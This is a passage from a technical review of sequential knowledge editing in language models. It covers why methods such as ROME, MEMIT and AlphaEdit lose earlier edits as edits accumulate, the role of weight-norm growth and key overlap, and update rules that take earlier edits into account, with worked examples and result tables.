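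The benchmarks also use different facts. ForgetBench's age questions all concern the same relation, and many of the invented people have common names, so their keys may be unusually similar. CounterFact covers many relations and kinds of subject. The choice of new answers can also affect how much general ability a model keeps. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, edited Qwen2.5-7B with MEMIT and measured its general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing gives 25 per cent. After 1,000 ordinary CounterFact edits, the score fell slightly, from 62.75 to 60.5 per cent. When Anand gave each fact the new answer intended for a different one, which produced many nonsensical statements, the score fell to 28 per cent.

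The most important difference is probably the number of separate weight updates. Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 edits in only 20 updates, while ForgetBench applies its 500 edits in sequence and may have needed up to 500 updates. The results for MEMIT fit this explanation. When Li and colleagues made 10,000 edits one at a time, the edited models produced no usable text. In their 2025 experiments, Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT2-XL in batches of 100, and MEMIT still had an efficacy of 94 per cent. The measures were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

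Anand comes closer to a direct test, using AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B. After 1,000 edits, the MMLU score was 23 per cent with batches of 50 and 57.5 per cent with batches of 200, but Anand ran these two batch sizes only once each. With the standard batch size, Anand made the same 1,000 edits in three different orders and got scores of 27.5, 24.5 and 51.75 per cent, so changing the order alone made nearly as large a difference as changing the batch size.

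In ForgetBench, MEMIT ruined both Llama models within ten edits, although it had made more than 1,000 single edits to GPT-J before sudden forgetting set in. The number of updates cannot explain this difference, and unsuitable settings are a more likely cause. Gu and colleagues used the defaults of a public editing package. Anand likewise kept the published settings, and MEMIT left Qwen2.5-7B mostly intact but destroyed Mistral-7B. A poor result can therefore reflect a bad match between model and settings more than how edits are stored.

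Reports of little loss over short sequences are consistent with these findings because the damage builds up as edits accumulate. Li and colleagues found the first 20 or so edits mostly harmless, but that result is a poor guide to what happens after hundreds. Anand found MMLU scores almost unchanged after 100 MEMIT edits, but MEMIT made all 100 in a single batch, so no later update had followed any of them.

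### How growing weights damage the model

Long sequences of edits make the edited matrices larger. The norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures its overall size. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8 of Llama3-8B and found that the norms of the edited matrices grew throughout the sequence. After 10,000 edits, the norms had roughly doubled with AlphaEdit and had grown to more than ten times their original size with MEMIT. The matrices in the other layers did not change.

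Larger matrices generally produce longer output vectors, and this matters because of how a transformer combines its layers. The hidden state after the last layer is a plain sum:

h = h₀ + Σ aᵢ + Σ mᵢ,

where h₀ is the vector for the token at the start, and aᵢ and mᵢ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of layer i. If one of these vectors grows much longer than the others, the sum points more and more in its direction. Take two vectors of equal length at right angles. Their sum lies halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each. If one becomes ten times as long, the sum is less than 6 degrees away from it. The model then normalises the hidden state before choosing a word, so the contributions of the other layers shrink in relative terms even though their weights have not changed.

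Gupta and colleagues measured this shift on 30,000 Wikipedia passages. In the unedited Llama3-8B, the feed-forward output of layer 8 made up about 1 per cent of the combined length of all the vectors in the sum. After 10,000 edits, its share was 7 per cent with AlphaEdit and almost 40 per cent with MEMIT. The edited layers together accounted for 85 per cent in the MEMIT model. Gupta and colleagues argue that this larger share lets the edited layers override the rest of the model, which helps the edits at first but later causes general damage.

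To test the idea, they added a penalty on the size of the weight changes to MEMIT's objective. After 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B, efficacy was 86 per cent with the penalty, compared with 50 per cent without it. Scores on general tasks also stayed up for much longer, but the generated text remained as repetitive as before. The improvements support their explanation but do not isolate the norm as the cause, because the penalty also keeps the matrix close to its earlier values in every other respect.

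Text quality improved only when Gupta and colleagues also stopped the edited models from assigning too much probability to the new answers. The edited models gave these answers average probabilities of 65 to 99 per cent, whereas the unedited models gave facts from their own training only 39 to 52 per cent. ENCORE, the editor the researchers built from these findings, therefore stops adjusting the value vector as soon as the new answer is the most probable one. Early stopping alone raised AlphaEdit's efficacy on Llama3-8B from 73 to 88 per cent, which suggests that raising the new answers' probabilities too far had contributed to the loss of older edits.

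The direction of the changes matters as well as their size. Anand added random noise to the layers an editor had changed and scaled it to match the size of the editor's changes in each layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, this noise left the MMLU score at 62.5 per cent. Stronger noise lowered the score, to 37 per cent at the highest level tested.

### When the edits survive and the model does not

In the same experiments, some models kept their edits but lost general ability. Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits with five combinations of model and editor, and in three of them the MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. AlphaEdit reduced Qwen2.5-7B to 27.5 per cent, while MEMIT and an aggressively tuned LoRA reduced Mistral-7B to 24 and 21 per cent. Yet edit success in these models stayed at 1.00, so a retention curve would have been flat, and the locality tests showed nothing unusual.

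A badly damaged model can still pass the edit-success test by ranking Glasgow above Ankara after the prompt about Gazi University, even if it can't write a sensible sentence about either city. Edit success can therefore stay perfect while everything else fails, and it may not drop until the damage affects the edited answers too.

The three AlphaEdit runs applied the same 1,000 edits in different orders, but one model still scored almost 52 per cent on MMLU while the other two were at chance. If a single fact had been enough to break the model, as with the faulty version of ROME, all three should have collapsed, so the damage must depend on how the edits combine.

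Even an unchanged MMLU score does not guarantee an intact model. Anand's main experiment concerned facts that nobody had edited, and whether the model still knew when to believe a document that contradicted its memory. For each fact, Anand gave the model a passage c along with the question q and computed

M(q, c) = log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer).

A high value of M means that the model favours the alternative, and a low value means that it favours the answer in its memory. Some passages agreed with the model's memory. Others presented the alternative as a genuine update, as a plain false claim, or as a claim with unsupported authority. Comparing M before and after editing, with the same question, passage and candidate answers, shows whether the edits made the model favour the alternative more or less.

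The clearest result came from a LoRA with cautious settings. After 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, the MMLU score was unchanged, but for passages with false claims, the spread of M across the 174 facts tested was 36 per cent smaller. The model distinguished less sharply between cases where it should trust the passage and cases where it should not.

A smaller spread would be harmless if the model were still most confident where it was right. To check this, Anand sorted the decisions by confidence and measured the error rate as the model answered progressively more of them, starting with the most confident. The average error rate along this curve rose by 0.107 with the cautious LoRA and by 0.102 with MEMIT, but only by 0.005 with random noise of matching size. Even noise strong enough to reduce MMLU to 37 per cent raised the average error rate by only 0.088, so general damage alone does not account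 for the effect. The cautious LoRA also did other damage, tripling the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

No single layer's change explains the loss either. MEMIT had edited five layers, and Anand saved the change to each one so that it could be applied separately. Applying any one change alone left the spread of M almost unchanged, but applying all five reduced it by 38 per cent. Leaving out any one of the five undid only about half of that reduction.

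The loss also affected answers in ordinary use. Anand had the models answer each question using three retrieved documents, one correct, one outdated and one misleading. The unedited Qwen2.5-7B answered 59 per cent correctly. After 1,000 edits, the figure was 47 per cent with the cautious LoRA, 45 per cent with MEMIT and 3 per cent with AlphaEdit. The size of the effect is less certain, because on Mistral-7B the same 1,000 edits with the cautious LoRA raised the average error rate by between 0.047 and 0.149, depending only on their order.

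## Interference between edits with overlapping keys

In their 2024 experiments, Gupta and colleagues never edited the same subject twice in one sample, but the models still lost earlier edits. The ROME formula shows how edits about different subjects can affect each other through the matrix W that they share. The interference of edit j with an earlier edit i is the change that edit j causes in the value W returns for the key kᵢ.

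### What one edit does to another

Edit j adds the matrix rⱼ(C⁻¹kⱼ)ᵀ / (kⱼᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) to W. Multiplying this matrix by kᵢ gives the change at the earlier key:

interference = rⱼ × p(j,i), where p(j,i) = (kⱼᵀC⁻¹kᵢ) / (kⱼᵀC⁻¹kⱼ).

The residual rⱼ is the vector change that edit j has to make at its own key. The key overlap p(j,i) is the fraction of that change that also reaches kᵢ. If the overlap is 0, edit j leaves edit i unchanged. If the two keys are identical, the overlap is 1 and edit j overwrites edit i completely. A negative overlap moves the value at kᵢ in the direction opposite to rⱼ.

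Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended this to a whole sequence. After n edits, the value at kᵢ is

Wₙkᵢ = vᵢ + Σ p(j,i) rⱼ,

with j running from i + 1 to n. Edits made before i do not appear in the sum, because the editor measured rᵢ on the matrix they had left and so corrected for them. The first edit has the most terms in its sum and the last edit has none. Interference therefore predicts an effect of age: at a fixed load, older edits should on average fare worse than newer ones.

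The formula is exact for ROME, which changes a single matrix and leaves the keys unchanged. *Memory by Design* (2026) defines interference the same way for layers that store associations while they process a sequence, and derives a ratio of the same form.

In this small example, a second edit almost erases the first. Let C be the identity matrix, let the values be single numbers, and start with W = (0, 0). Writing the value 1 at k₁ = (1, 0) gives W = (1, 0). The second edit should write −1 at k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6. W returns 0.6 at k₂, so the residual is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6. Adding −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) gives W = (0.04, −1.28), which returns −1 at k₂. But the value at k₁ has moved by 0.6 × −1.6 = −0.96, from 1 to 0.04. Other weights would return both intended values.

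The first edit contributed to its own loss by raising the output at k₂ from 0 to 0.6, which enlarged the second residual from −1 to −1.6. If the second target value had also been 1, the residual would have been 0.4, and k₁ would return 1.24. For any two keys of length 1 with overlap c, k₁ returns (1 − c²)v₁ + cv₂ after the second edit. With the values 1 and −1, the output at k₁ is 0.89 for an overlap of 0.1 and −0.71 for an overlap of 0.9.

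The result also depends on the order of the edits. If the edit at k₂ comes first, k₁ ends up with the correct value and k₂ returns −0.04. With orthogonal keys, the order would make no difference. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) reports that order also affected the final model when knowledge was erased from models of 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters, and that the effect was larger when the erasures overlapped more. Some of the erased knowledge partly returned after later erasures, so interference may undo deletions as well as insertions.

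### When the shifts cancel and when they add up

Most pairs of edits overlap far less than in the example, so interference depends mainly on the sum over many later edits. Suppose 1,000 edits follow, each with a residual of length 1 and an overlap of magnitude 0.02. Each shifts the old value by 0.02. If all the shifts point the same way, they add up to 20, far more than any single edit changes. If they point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the total is about 0.02 × √1000, or 0.6. The shifts add up only if both the residuals point in similar directions and the overlaps mostly have the same sign.

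*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how the changes accumulate in Llama-2 7B. The researchers added up all the updates to an edited matrix and calculated the largest singular value of the total, which is the most the combined edits can change the output for any key of length 1. For updates of equal size, this value would grow in proportion to the number of edits if they all had the same direction, and would stay constant if all their keys and residuals were orthogonal to one another.

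| Editor | After 10 edits | After 50 edits | After 100 edits | After 200 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |

With MEND, the number grew ninefold between 10 and 100 edits, so most of the updates evidently pushed in the same direction. With ROME, it only doubled over the same range, which suggests that the updates mostly pushed in different directions. It then almost quadrupled between 100 and 200 edits, so the later updates were either larger or better aligned. For MEMIT, alignment alone is unlikely to explain the growth. Even if the second hundred updates had been perfectly aligned, their average size would have had to be about 9 for the number to reach 935. That average is larger than the change the first ten updates produced together.

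Ma and colleagues illustrate the accumulation with an extreme case in which repeating the same edit N times makes the total change N times as large. This would not happen with ROME if the target value stayed the same, because the correct value would already be in place before the second edit, leaving a residual of zero. Different edits with similar keys and similar answers could still push the weights in a shared direction.

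They also compared the values that ROME had written for the first 100 edits with the values the matrix returned for the same keys after 200 edits. In a two-dimensional plot of the principal components, the two sets lay far apart. When they applied their method, PRUNE, which shrinks the largest singular values of the accumulated change, the later values stayed close to the originals. This is direct evidence that later edits move the values of earlier ones, and that much of the movement comes from a few shared directions. The plot does not show which of the 100 edits still worked, so it does not establish how far a value can move before its edit fails.

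Updates were also correlated in models that take both images and text. According to *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026), early edits changed many different weights, while later ones kept changing the same small set. The correlations were mostly positive and became strong late in the sequence, so the updates could cancel each other only slightly.

### How much keys overlap in real models

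Hu and colleagues measured key overlap in eleven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families, with up to 13 billion parameters. They chose 128 CounterFact facts that all the models could complete and recorded the key at the last token of each subject in every layer. They estimated C from Wikipedia text and calculated p for every pair of facts, without editing any of the models. If all the keys had been orthogonal after rescaling by C, p would have been zero for every pair of different facts.

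No layer of any model met this standard. The overlaps averaged about zero and most were close to it, but a few were very large. In the last layers of Llama3-8B and Llama3.1-8B, the angles between rescaled keys clustered around 90 degrees, while the angles between raw keys did not. Most facts therefore seem to be nearly orthogonal in these models, but only in the rescaled space that the ROME formula uses.

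In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a change at the key for Vladimir Mayakovsky would carry over to Vladimir Bukovsky at 98 per cent of its size, and a change at Bukovsky's key would carry over to Mayakovsky at 87 per cent. The two numbers differ because p divides by the rescaled length of the later edit's key. In GPT-J both were 100 per cent. Hu and colleagues infer that an edit making French the native language of one man would do the same for the other. They attribute such overlaps to the close relation between the facts, although "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1", which come from different companies, also had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J.

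A simpler explanation is that these names end in the same token. GPT-J's feed-forward layers run in parallel with attention, so the first one receives no information from the earlier tokens of a name, and two names with the same last token have exactly the same key there. The lists of top pairs in the 2024 version of *Knowledge in Superposition* fit this explanation well. Seven pairs had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J, including Pierre Trabaud with Patrick Rambaud and Croatia with the Independent State of Croatia. The next highest value was only 0.13, for Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000. These extreme cases are a poor guide to real edits, because ROME and MEMIT edit higher layers, where the hidden state can represent the whole name.

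Hu and colleagues also report that overlap decreases with model size and increases towards the later layers. They use kurtosis for both comparisons, which is high when most values lie near the average and a few lie far from it. Kurtosis does not change if all the overlaps become ten times as large, so it does not measure how much interference to expect. A few pairs with identical last tokens would also raise it sharply in the first layers. The trend with size has some independent support, since the plotted overlaps in the first layer concentrate more tightly around zero in the larger models. The trend across layers is much less certain because it rests mainly on kurtosis.

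### Does overlap make loss unavoidable?

From the formula and these measurements, Hu and colleagues conclude that lossless editing over a long sequence would require orthogonal keys, and that overlap is the fundamental reason such editing fails. Some overlap is necessary for this kind of loss, because if the keys are orthogonal in the rescaled space, every term in the sum is zero and later edits cannot disturb earlier ones through W. Whether overlap is enough to cause the loss depends on several premises.

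An edit can survive a slight shift in its value, because the model's answer can stay the same. Small overlaps between keys may therefore do no visible harm for a long time.

Hu and colleagues also assume that the shifts add up, writing that without orthogonality the interference accumulates linearly and eventually tends to infinity. Interference grows linearly only if the shifts point the same way, which is less likely when the overlaps average zero. The residuals also limit each other. In the two-key example, repeating both edits once, in the same order and with the same values, raises the output at k₁ from 0.04 to 0.65, and further repetitions bring it ever closer to 1. If the keys and target values stay fixed and some matrix maps every key to its value, each ROME update moves W closer to that matrix or leaves the distance unchanged.

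In practice, the targets change as edits accumulate. ROME finds each new value by gradient descent on the current model, so damage from earlier edits can lead to larger residuals, which cause more interference. Editing methods that change several layers also alter the keys. This feedback could explain runaway growth better than overlap alone.

The sum's most important premise is that the editor is ROME, which uses the same C for every edit and no information about the keys of earlier edits. A different update rule can give the same pair of keys a different overlap. A matrix can return any chosen values for as many keys as each key has coordinates, provided that no key is a linear combination of the others. The keys need not be orthogonal, but overlapping keys can require larger weights. For example, if two keys have an overlap of 0.99, some weights return 1 for one key and −1 for the other,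 but one of those weights has to be about −14. Satisfying both edits is impossible only when their keys are identical and their values differ, which can happen when both edits concern the same subject.

Liu and colleagues tested this by making 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, one at a time, with a rule designed to give the same result as a single batch. The new answer was still the most probable one for 98.8 per cent of the edits after the first 1,000 and for 91.3 per cent after all 10,000. Rules that did not account for earlier edits typically failed after a few hundred. The model and dataset were the same for all the rules, so overlap in the original keys cannot by itself make rapid loss inevitable. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of overlap, because the better rule also relies on keys and residuals that stay fixed. Even with the better rule, edits worked on only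 54 per cent of paraphrases after the first 1,000 and 49 per cent after all 10,000.

Only a limited number of keys can be orthogonal. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple memory that adds up associations without correcting for the ones already there. The number of associations in this memory can be at most d(1 + ε²), where d is the number of coordinates in a key and ε² is the mean squared interference. Up to d associations can in principle avoid interference, but beyond that some is unavoidable, whichever model produces the keys. GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 coordinates, so 10,000 facts in such a memory would have an ε² of at least 0.56, where the wanted signal has size 1. An editor that works with residuals can do better than this with up to d associations, but with more than d, even the best matrix generally cannot fit them all exactly.

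Removing all overlap would also be a problem. Abdulla and colleagues point out that a memory can match a paraphrase to a stored fact because their keys are similar. A useful memory needs keys that overlap strongly between wordings of the same fact and only slightly between different facts.

### Superimposed noise

The formula has two factors, and most editors try to reduce only the overlap. *DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) examines both. It writes each update as αβᵀ, where α is the change in the output and β determines which keys trigger it, so the value at a key k changes by (kᵀβ)α. This form covers ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. In all three, α is the residual (up to a constant), and only the calculation of β differs.

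Cao and colleagues call the combined effect of the other edits superimposed noise. For edit e, they define it as

‖Σ αᵢβᵢᵀkₑ‖² − ‖αₑβₑᵀkₑ‖²,

where the sum covers all edits in the sequence, and they average the result over all edits. They subtract the squared length of the edit's own change from the squared length of the total change. Multiplying out the first square gives terms of the form (kₑᵀβᵢ)(αᵢᵀαⱼ)(βⱼᵀkₑ), so the noise depends on how strongly other edits respond to the key and on how far their changes point in the same direction.

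The two-key example shows a flaw in the definition. The first edit made a change of 1 at k₁, but the total change there is now 0.04, so its noise is 0.04² − 1², or about −1, although the edit is almost gone. The second edit works perfectly, yet its noise is (−1)² − (−1.6)² = −1.56. The measure compares only lengths, and it counts earlier edits that the residual has already corrected for. A very large positive value does show that outputs have moved far from where they started, but a value near zero doesn't guarantee that the edits are intact.

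Cao and colleagues made 3,000 single CounterFact edits to GPT2-XL and Llama3-8B. As the noise rose, the share of successful edits first fell slowly and then, past a certain level, sharply. With MEMIT on Llama3-8B, the average noise was 1.8 after 200 edits, 2,781 after 500 and 111,939 after 3,000. They also measured the average of kᵀβ, the response of one edit to the key of another, in the highest edited layer:

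| Edits to Llama3-8B | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.0215 | 0.0100 |
| 500 | 0.0323 | 0.0064 |
| 1,000 | 0.2001 | 0.0044 |
| 3,000 | 0.4809 | 0.0023 |

MEMIT's β depends only on the edit's key and on a matrix computed before editing, so the average β would have stayed roughly constant if the keys had kept the same distribution. It rose to almost 0.5, which suggests that the keys became larger or more alike, probably because MEMIT had also changed the layers below. If so, editing itself creates some of the overlap, and measurements on an unedited model, like those of Hu and colleagues, will underestimate it.

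AlphaEdit's average response fell as edits accumulated, but the total response, which is the average multiplied by the number of edits, grew from 2 after 200 edits to about 7 after 3,000. The average includes both positive and negative responses, so a clearly positive total means that they did not fully cancel.

DeltaEdit keeps AlphaEdit's β and restricts α to reduce the other factor. When the accumulated change at a new edit's key is unusually large compared with recent edits, DeltaEdit trains α to be orthogonal to the main directions of all earlier changes. *O-Edit* (Cai and Cao, 2024) had used a similar constraint for ROME and MEMIT, and also kept new updates away from directions that matter for ordinary text.

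Orthogonal changes can still interfere with each other. A later edit shifts the old value if it responds to the old key. Shifts at right angles cannot cancel each other, but they add up much more slowly than shifts in the same direction. The output also has only as many orthogonal directions as it has coordinates. GPT2-XL has 1,600, which is fewer than the number of edits in the experiment, so DeltaEdit blocks at most three-quarters of the directions.

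After 3,000 edits, the new answer was the most probable one for the following percentages of CounterFact prompts:

| Model | Prompt | AlphaEdit | DeltaEdit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL | Original | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| GPT2-XL | Paraphrased | 46.2 | 54.4 |
| Llama3-8B | Original | 77.1 | 93.9 |
| Llama3-8B | Paraphrased | 53.9 | 56.5 |

On ZsRE, DeltaEdit's advantage on the original prompts was at most about two percentage points. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of answers in ZsRE, which makes the changes less likely to point in the same direction. That fits their account, though they did not test the effect of answer similarity on its own.

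AlphaEdit reached 77 per cent on Llama3-8B even though Cao and colleagues applied every edit separately, so a large number of weight updates alone does not explain its poor result in ForgetBench after only 500 edits. Yet when Liu and colleagues made single edits to the instruction-tuned version of the same model, AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000, so its results vary even between similar experiments.

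DeltaEdit's gains suggest that the direction of the residuals affects retention, but the gains do not correspond closely to the drop in measured noise. On GPT2-XL, DeltaEdit reduced the noise only modestly yet prevented more than half of AlphaEdit's failures on the original prompts. Restricting α may also make the updates smaller, which could protect earlier edits whether or not the remaining changes are orthogonal.

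## Update rules that take earlier edits into account

In the two-key example, ROME's second edit left the value at the first key at 0.04 instead of 1. An editor that solved for both facts together would have found W = (1, −2), which satisfies both edits exactly. The first weight must be 1 to return 1 at k₁ = (1, 0), and the second must then be −2 to return −1 at k₂ = (0.6, 0.8).

An editor can also reach these weights one edit at a time. After the first edit, W is (1, 0), and the second edit has to change the output at k₂ by −1.6. ROME adds a multiple of k₂ to W, which also changes the output at k₁. Adding a multiple of (0, 1), which is perpendicular to k₁, leaves the output at k₁ unchanged. The component of k₂ in that direction is 0.8, so the multiple has to be −1.6/0.8 = −2.

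Protecting the old key requires a larger total weight change in this example. The vector (1, −2) has a length of 2.24, compared with 1.28 for ROME's (0.04, −1.28). For two keys of length 1 with overlap c, the perpendicular step is 1/√(1 − c²) times as long as ROME's, which is 1.25 times at an overlap of 0.6 and about 7 times at 0.99. The total change is larger mainly when the new edit conflicts with the old one. If the second target had also been 1, the joint solution would be (1, 0.5), with a length of 1.12, and ROME's weights would still have a length of 1.28.

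Sequential editing therefore doesn't have to lose what batch editing keeps, as long as the editor remembers enough about the earlier keys.

### Three kinds of rule

Liu and colleagues sort editors by how they use earlier edits. Their formulas start from MEMIT's objective, where C₀ represents the ordinary keys. Let Aₜ be the running sum C₀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜkₜᵀ, and let r⁰ₜ = vₜ − W₀kₜ be the residual of edit t on the original matrix W₀.

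A *history-agnostic* rule uses only the ordinary keys and the new one:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + r⁰ₜkₜᵀ(C₀ + kₜkₜᵀ)⁻¹.

A *history-regularised* rule replaces the matrix in brackets with the running sum:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + r⁰ₜkₜᵀAₜ⁻¹.

The inverse of Aₜ shrinks the update along directions that earlier edits use, just as C⁻¹ shrinks it along directions that ordinary text uses. Liu and colleagues put AlphaEdit, which penalizes changes at earlier keys, in this class.

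A *batch-equivalent* rule gives the same matrix after every edit as a single batch of all the edits so far:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + (r⁰ₜ − (Wₜ₋₁ − W₀)kₜ)kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹.

The added term subtracts the change that earlier edits have already made to the output at the new key. The brackets then contain vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ, the residual on the current matrix. So the last two rules differ only in which matrix the editor uses to measure the residual.

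The two-key example shows how much it matters to take earlier edits into account. Setting C₀ to 0.1 times the identity matrix slightly penalises larger changes, so the editor no longer fits the targets exactly. The table gives the final outputs at k₁ and k₂, which should be 1 and −1.

| Keys in the rule | Residual on the original matrix | Residual on the current matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New key only | 0.36 and −0.36 | 0.07 and −0.86 |
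| Earlier keys too | 0.84 and −0.33 | 0.80 and −0.80 |

The outputs 0.80 and −0.80 are the batch solution, which splits the error evenly between the two edits. If the rule uses the earlier keys but the original residual, the old edit survives and the new one falls short, because the original residual doesn't account for the first edit having already pushed the output at k₂ the wrong way. If the rule uses the current residual but only the new key, the new edit mostly works and the old one is nearly lost.

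This also explains why two papers appear to contradict each other about AlphaEdit. In *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that its sequential updates add up to exactly the update that a single batch would make, while Liu and colleagues treat it as falling short of batch editing. Each proof is correct under its own definition of the residual, which Wang and colleagues measure on the current matrix and Liu and colleagues define on the original one.

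Even an exact proof of equivalence to a batch edit covers only the keys and values the editor feeds into the formula. If the editor computes them on an already edited model, the equivalent batch contains targets that earlier edits have distorted. Liu and colleagues avoid this in their batch-equivalent rule by computing every key and residual on a saved copy of the original model. This breaks the feedback loop in which damage enlarges the residuals and larger residuals cause more damage. It is hard to tell how much of the rule's advantage comes from the correction term and how much from these fixed targets.

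### Matching a batch one edit at a time

To derive the rule, start from the batch solution. After t edits, the total change to the matrix is Dₜ = BₜAₜ⁻¹, where Bₜ is the sum of all the products r⁰ᵢkᵢᵀ. A new edit with key k and original residual r⁰ adds kkᵀ to A and r⁰kᵀ to B. Since Bₜ = DₜAₜ and Aₜ = Aₜ₊₁ − kkᵀ, the new batch solution is

Dₜ₊₁ = (DₜAₜ₊₁ − Dₜkkᵀ + r⁰kᵀ)Aₜ₊₁⁻¹ = Dₜ + (r⁰ − Dₜk)kᵀAₜ₊₁⁻¹.

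Adding W₀ to both sides gives the batch-equivalent rule.

The expensive part is the inverse. For LLaMA-3-8B, A has 14,336 rows and as many columns. The Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury identity gives the new inverse from the old one without inverting anything again:

Aₜ₊₁⁻¹ = Aₜ⁻¹ − (Aₜ⁻¹kkᵀAₜ⁻¹) / (1 + kᵀAₜ⁻¹k).

The editor has to store only this inverse and the original matrix, about 1 GB per edited layer, however many edits it makes. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits this way in about 9 hours, compared with 16 hours for MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit.

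A and B are plain sums, so if the keys and targets are fixed, the order of the edits has no effect on the final matrix. An edit that fails after 10,000 edits would also have failed if it had been the last of them. Under this rule, retention therefore depends on the total number of edits and not on when each one was made.

That is true only in exact arithmetic. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of computing the same rule on Qwen3-8B, all with ordinary 32-bit numbers. The success rates are percentages of CounterFact edits.

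| Computation | 2,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Update both the inverse and the weights step by step | 95.3 | 81.2 |
| Recompute the inverse, update the weights step by step | 96.9 | 88.2 |
| Recompute the whole change from A, B and W₀ | 97.6 | 91.3 |
| Single batch | 97.6 | 91.3 |

The fastest version lost ten percentage points to rounding errors alone, which is unrelated to how many facts the layer can hold. After each edit, the accurate version solves the whole batch problem again from two running sums, without using the previously edited matrix.

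### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the norm of the edited matrix. They assume that no key is longer than some limit K and no residual longer than R. They also assume that keys cover every direction well enough for the average of kkᵀ to have no eigenvalue below a positive number α. With λ as the smallest eigenvalue of the ordinary keys' matrix, the norm of Wₜ exceeds that of W₀ by at most

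- tR/(2√λ) for history-agnostic rules,
- (RK/α)(1 + log t) for history-regularised rules,
- RK/α for batch-equivalent rules.

If updates ignore earlier edits, each can be as large as the first, so the bound on their sum grows linearly with the number of edits. If Aₜ grows in proportion to t in every direction, its inverse shrinks like 1/t, so the bound on the sum of the history-regularised updates grows logarithmically. In the batch solution BₜAₜ⁻¹, the growth of Bₜ cancels the shrinking of Aₜ⁻¹.

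To show that the bounds can be reached, Liu and colleagues use a matrix with a single weight, which starts at 0. C₀ is 1, and the key and residual are 1 for every edit. After 100 edits, the weight is 50 under the history-agnostic rule, 4.2 under the history-regularised rule and 0.99 under the batch-equivalent rule. But all 100 edits have the same target value, 1, and the first two rules overshoot it only because the residual is always computed on the original matrix. If it were computed on the current matrix, the weight would settle close to 1 even under the history-agnostic rule.

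The condition on α is also hard to meet. A set of keys can't span more directions than it has keys, so in LLaMA-3-8B the edits' own keys can't meet the condition until there are at least 14,336 of them. The proofs of the last two bounds rely on this condition, so they don't cover the first 10,000 edits on this model. Liu and colleagues add that R and K can grow as the weights do, so explosive growth near collapse doesn't contradict the theory.

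The measured norms nevertheless follow the predicted ranking. Under history-agnostic rules they rose quickly, and the models lost much of their language ability within a few hundred edits. With history-regularised MEMIT, the norm jumped at around 6,000 edits, when sentiment classification and edit success fell sharply. With batch-equivalent MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, the norm of layer 4 rose from 170 after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 212 after 10,000, though more slowly towards the end. The norm of layer 8 rose from 191 to 214, and those of layers 5 to 7 grew by 4 to 7 per cent.

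Liu, Liu and Li (2026) prove in *BetaEdit* that taking earlier edits into account reduces the total weight change if no two updates conflict, meaning that the sum of the products of their matching entries is never negative. The two-key example, where protecting k₁ made the weights larger, breaks this condition because ROME's updates are (1, 0) and (−0.96, −1.28), whose products sum to −0.96. When both targets are 1, the updates don't conflict and the joint solution is smaller than ROME's.

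They also tested whether any stronger restraint would work as well. In runs of 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, they doubled MEMIT's weight on ordinary keys and, separately, replaced the earlier edits' keys in the running sum with keys from randomly chosen subjects. Both changes slowed the growth of the model's weights somewhat but also noticeably reduced editing success. So the benefit depends on which keys the rule protects, and limiting changes to the matrix in general doesn't provide it.

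### Ten thousand single edits

The run of 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B described earlier used batch-equivalent MEMIT. The table gives its results in more detail, as percentages, and adds a second run on ZsRE. An edit counts as successful if the new answer is the model's top prediction.

| Measure | 1,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CounterFact, success | 98.8 | 95.7 | 91.3 |
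| CounterFact, paraphrases | 54.4 | 51.6 | 49.0 |
| CounterFact, locality | 11.3 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| MMLU after CounterFact edits | 72.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| ZsRE, success | 94.8 | 93.4 | 90.9 |
| ZsRE, paraphrases | 89.1 | 86.7 | 84.5 |
| ZsRE, locality | 38.2 | 37.8 | 37.2 |

The low locality score on CounterFact mostly reflects a strict test. The model has to give the original answer about a neighbouring subject as its top prediction, and many models rarely do so even before editing. With a similar test, Liu, Liu and Li measured about 14 per cent on the unedited Qwen3-4B, a smaller model of the same family. If the larger model starts from a similar level, it lost perhaps a third of these answers to editing. On LLaMA3-8B, batch-equivalent AlphaEdit scored 20.8 per cent after 10,000 edits, close to the unedited model's 22 per cent.

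The poor score on CounterFact paraphrases was nearly as low after the first 1,000 edits, so forgetting explains little of it. Methods with a side memory did worse on this measure. After 10,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, GRACE answered 100 per cent of the original prompts correctly but 14 per cent of the paraphrases, and WISE scored 97 and 23 per cent. Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit scored 93 and 71 per cent.

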